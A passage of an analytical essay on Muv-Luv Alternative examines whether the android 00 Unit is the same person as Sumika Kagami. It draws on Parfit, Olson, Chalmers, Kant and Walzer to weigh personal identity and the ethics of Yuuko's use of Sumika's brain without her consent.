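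The argument applies to the 00 Unit only if her computer reproduces the organisation of Sumika's brain, and the story is vague about how the computer works. But she faints from jealousy in the middle of a battle, which would be strange behaviour for a machine that merely imitated Sumika, so it is reasonable to treat her as a person.

### The case that Sumika survived

Derek Parfit begins his discussion of personal identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a teleporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of all his cells while destroying them, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers his life and continues his plans. Sumika's transfer is similar, except that her new brain is a quantum computer.

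Parfit's account relies on direct psychological links, such as remembering what someone did, carrying out what they intended or keeping their beliefs and character. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they share at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so an old woman can be continuous with a child whose experiences she has forgotten.

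The links also need the right sort of cause. The strictest version requires the same brain to keep working, which would rule out the android being Sumika. Looser versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit thinks the cause matters little, and on that view the android has a good claim to be Sumika. She has Sumika's memories of captivity, grief for the dead Takeru and hatred of the BETA, and she had all of these before anyone began to restore her.

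The time loop outlasted the brain and ended with the android, which also fits the idea that Sumika was the same person throughout. But this isn't proof, because the loop might depend only on a longing for Takeru, and a successor with the same longing could have kept it going.

Parfit would not be very troubled by this uncertainty. He argues that once we know all the physical and psychological facts, there may be no further fact about whether the replica is "really" the same person, and that people should care about continuity rather than identity. If Takeru knew every detail of how Yuuko built the android, there might be nothing more for him to discover about whether it is Sumika.

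### The case that she died

In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson defends the view that each of us is a living organism and lasts only as long as that organism stays alive. On this view, memory and character don't determine whether you survive, and a surgeon who puts your brain into another body has only moved an organ, much like a kidney. The android isn't an organism, so if Olson is right, she cannot be Sumika, however much she remembers.

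The BETA had destroyed everything except Sumika's brain long before Yuuko made the 00 Unit. If a brain in a cylinder is just an organ, Sumika was already dead, and Yuuko killed nobody. That is an odd result, because Kasumi read a name in that brain and became friends with whoever was thinking it. Peter van Inwagen, who also takes people to be organisms, avoids this result by allowing that a person can survive as only a living brain. On his version, Sumika was alive in the cylinder and died when Yuuko took her out of it.

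Another argument that Sumika died doesn't assume that people are organisms. Chalmers asks what would happen if a scanner copied a brain without damaging it. The original person would still be there, so the copy would be someone else. It is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into that person. If Yuuko had been able to keep the brain alive, the girl in the cylinder could have met the android, and she would surely have denied that it was her.

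Chalmers weighs the copying argument against one based on the gradual replacement of neurons. If the patient survives each small step, she survives the whole process, and it seems arbitrary to say that doing it quickly would kill her. He doesn't claim to know which argument is right about uploads that destroy the brain, and he regards gradual replacement as the safest method. Sumika's neurons weren't replaced gradually, so anyone who says she survived needs a good answer to the copying argument. Parfit's answer would be that even if there were two Sumikas, each would have what matters in survival.

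### Memories from the other Sumika

The android presumably also received memories from the Sumika of the peaceful world, so she seems to remember a school life that the girl in the cylinder never had. Most philosophical examples avoid this complication.

Parfit discusses a similar case, in which Jane receives copies of some of Paul's memories of Venice and seems to remember a trip she never took. He calls these quasi-memories, which are memory-like states that come in the right way from somebody's real experience, but not necessarily one's own. A few of them would not turn Jane into Paul. In another example, Parfit imagines operations that replace more and more of his cells until the result is a replica of Greta Garbo. He thinks there is no sharp line where he stops existing.

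The 00 Unit is somewhere on a similar scale between the two Sumikas. If only a little of her came from the peaceful world, she is the girl from the cylinder with some borrowed memories. If most of her everyday character came from there, she is more accurately described as a new person made from two girls. The story gives no way to tell how much came from each. The trauma and the desire for revenge belong to the girl from the cylinder, but the punching and the teasing could have come from either.

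Takeru is a good reason not to conclude too quickly that the 00 Unit is a new person. If mixed memories are enough to make someone new, then he is new too. He remembers more than one run through the war, yet nobody concludes that he isn't Takeru. *Grand Narratives Blossom Still* (Bruno, 2017), a master's thesis on the series, describes his many versions as effectively merging into one character.

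Takeru is also a poor judge of whether the restoration worked. He grew up with the other Sumika and had never met the one in the cylinder, so when he recognises the android, he is comparing her to someone else. According to Muv-Luv Wiki, the forces that created the loop erased every memory and record of her from the world at war, leaving only her remains. No childhood friend or relative could say whether the android was acting like herself. She, in turn, puts him in the place of the Takeru she lost, who is dead.

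### A personality learned from Takeru

Christopher Farris, who reviewed the anime's second season for Anime News Network, thinks this part of the story doesn't work. He describes Sumika's arc as "learning about her own personality via Takeru telling her about it", and says she swings between traumatised outbursts and a generic fondness for him. He finds it ironic that the plot has to recreate her for an audience that never knew her.

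This complaint about storytelling is also a decent objection to the claim that Sumika survived. Suppose a family tells a woman with amnesia that she used to be cheerful and a bit clumsy, and she starts behaving that way. Even if they described her inaccurately, she is the same person because she has the same brain and body. The android has neither Sumika's brain nor her body, so if her personality comes from Takeru's description, it is evidence of little besides what he remembers.

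In the extreme version of this, which Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, someone rebuilds a dead person from records such as writings and videos. He points out that if uploading from a brain scan counts as survival, an accurate enough reconstruction might count too. But Takeru's memories are a thin record of Sumika. He didn't notice her feelings for years, and her diaries contained plenty he didn't know.

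The obvious reply to Farris is that the games gave players much longer to get to know Sumika. He contrasts the anime with more than 45 hours of visual novel, and in The Games Cabin, Yoshimune puts the text of the two games at over 40 light novels. In Twinfinite's *The Big Muv-Luv Interview*, the producer Kazutoshi Matsumura estimates that animating the whole story would take 360 episodes, whereas the anime had 24. Players of *Extra* have seen Sumika's moods and habits directly and can recognise them in the android without relying on Takeru.

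That answers the complaint about drama, but it doesn't settle who the 00 Unit is. The player spends nearly all of those hours with the Sumika of the peaceful world and so, like Takeru, compares the 00 Unit with her instead of with the Sumika whose mind was rebuilt.

### Bruno's reading

Bruno firmly disagrees. He calls the 00 Unit an "emulation" of Sumika's personality and writes that the game clearly states she isn't Sumika. In his view, Takeru has no way to bring back the "true" Sumika of the world at war.

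His own table undermines this, because it has a single list of traits for "Sumika Kagami /00-Unit", including her ribbon, her short temper and her being a childhood friend. His description of the android draws on an official art book from 2012, which says that the 00 Unit "is the Kagami Sumika of the world of Alternative" and that her mind was transferred into a silicon-based body. The comment under the table makes the weaker claim that the android is essentially different from the Sumika in *Extra*, which is true but was already true of the girl in the cylinder.

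Bruno has a theoretical reason to want the android to be someone other than Sumika. He is arguing against the critic Hiroki Azuma, who thinks death has lost its meaning in stories where a player can reload or a character can reappear in another setting. Bruno replies that *Muv-Luv* makes death matter again, because no choice can save the cast. A Sumika who came back from the dead would be an awkward exception. But he doesn't really need to deny that she came back, since the android also dies in every ending.

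### Yuuko's defence

The best argument for Yuuko is that she knew what would happen if she failed, because Takeru had already lived through the defeat and she had memories of it too. Ethical puzzles about sacrificing one person to save many usually stipulate the outcome instead, so critics can fairly ask how anyone could be so sure.

Leaving Sumika alone would not have saved her either, because her brain depended on a captured reactor underneath a base that the BETA would eventually have overrun. Yuuko also could not look for a volunteer in the same position, since there were no other survivors. If Sumika was reliving what the BETA did to her, waiting might have been the cruellest option.

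This is a strong case, and the argument from suffering is the weakest part of it. If Sumika survived the transfer, it didn't end her suffering, because the android woke up with the trauma intact. If she died, her suffering ended, but then Yuuko can't also take credit for giving her a life with Takeru. What Yuuko did to her depends on the answer about identity:

| If the android is... | What Yuuko did to the girl in the cylinder | Whose agreement the android can give |
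|---|---|---|
| Sumika | gave her a new body without asking | her own, but only afterwards |
| a successor with Sumika's mind | ended her life and copied her | the successor's |
| a new person with mixed memories | ended her life and used part of her mind | the new person's |

Immanuel Kant's rule is that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. The rule allows a passenger to use a bus driver as a means, because the driver has agreed to the job and can leave it. Kant's example of a violation is a false promise to repay a loan, which is wrong because the lender cannot agree to a plan he doesn't know about. Sumika likewise could not agree to Yuuko's plan for her brain, because she didn't know about it.

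Kant makes no exception for extinction. He even defended the proverb "let justice be done, though the world perish", although he took it to mean that the world's scoundrels would perish, which is much easier to accept. Most people would find his rule very hard to follow when the whole world is at stake.

Michael Walzer takes a middle position. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allows leaders to break the normal rules in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind. In an earlier essay on "dirty hands", he argues that a politician may be right to do something terrible and still be guilty of it. The second argument fits Yuuko better than Muv-Luv Wiki's verdict that her sacrifices were "extremely trivial" compared to the results. The wiki also reports her extensive guilt, and she would have little to feel guilty about if the sacrifices were trivial.

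Walzer's supreme emergency exception covers only what the emergency requires. Making the 00 Unit plausibly qualifies, but Yuuko's release of live BETA at her own base, which led to Marimo's death, is much harder to defend.

### Does her later willingness count?

No plot summary mentions anyone asking Sumika, while she was in the cylinder, whether she agreed to be used for the 00 Unit. Asking her would have been difficult at first, but once Kasumi had befriended her, Yuuko could at least have had Kasumi try.

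The other Sumika expressed a view closer to refusal than consent. She promised Takeru she would not forget him, but she lost her memories anyway. Whatever the android agreed to later, she couldn't consent to that loss on the other Sumika's behalf.

The android's willingness to fight is more convincing. She wanted to kill the BETA before Takeru had calmed her down, so Yuuko didn't have to give her the idea. She also disobeyed the plan by trying to leave Takeru behind, which suggests she could make her own decisions. But her makers controlled the coolant that kept her alive, and they had deliberately used the boy she loved to make her stable enough for combat. Refusing would also have meant letting him and everyone else die. Her agreement to fight deserves respect as her own decision, but it can't retroactively authorise her creation.

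Yoshimune discusses his main theme in The Games Cabin's *"Muv-Luv" Author Kouki Yoshimune, Mafia Kajita, and BRZRK Discuss "Standpoint/View Point"*, the second part of the interview. He describes reading the last letters of young Japanese soldiers at the Yasukuni Shrine, which commemorates Japan's war dead. He thinks that deep down they must have hated dying, and that they wrote beautiful letters to reassure their families. On this view, someone can be forced into a sacrifice and still make it out of love. He also wonders what players who call Takeru too slow to shoot think about the free will of the characters who chose to die.

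He states the moral more directly in a Siliconera interview, saying the game is meant to teach that ordinary life is vulnerable and "peace isn't free of charge". He set the theme first and then designed the characters to reinforce it, with Sumika as the undisputed main heroine. That gives some support to Bruno's main argument that the series uses lovable girls to deliver political messages. The scenario writer Hirohiko Yoshida told Bruno that the characters were there to sweeten the way into a cruel story.

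Most of Bruno's political examples concern Meiya and the other cadets, whose families introduce the player to Japan's government and the United Nations. But his argument also applies to the 00 Unit. A player who adores Sumika and sees her go willingly may accept her sacrifice for peace without asking who imposed it on her. Bruno goes too far when he says players don't resist such messages, since Yoshimune himself describes players who turn away angrily when the game becomes preachy.

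### How far the humans resemble the BETA

The BETA reduced their prisoner Sumika to a brain so that they could study her. Yuuko kept the brain in the BETA's cylinder and turned the mind in it into a weapon, much as the BETA make soldiers from recycled human bodies. If the two zeros do stand for her lack of life, the humans also named her according to the BETA's view that she was not alive.

Yuuko herself makes a different comparison to the BETA when Takeru turns down her offer to let him kill her over Marimo's death. She tells him that without control over his emotions, he would be just another BETA. By that standard, Yuuko would be the least BETA-like person on the base, but the standard is strange, since the BETA show no sign of losing their tempers.

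Yoshimune's explanation works better. When an interviewer recalls that he called the BETA a symbol of faceless crowds on the internet, he replies that the point is "communication failure", a lack of compassion and imagination towards others. The BETA have neither because they don't think there is anyone there to imagine. Yuuko knows that Sumika is a person. She lets Kasumi befriend Sumika and reunites her with Takeru, though both also serve the project, and she feels guilty about what she has done. Her use of Sumika is still harmful, and knowing that Sumika is a person leaves her with less excuse than the BETA have, but it also means that Takeru can argue with her about it.
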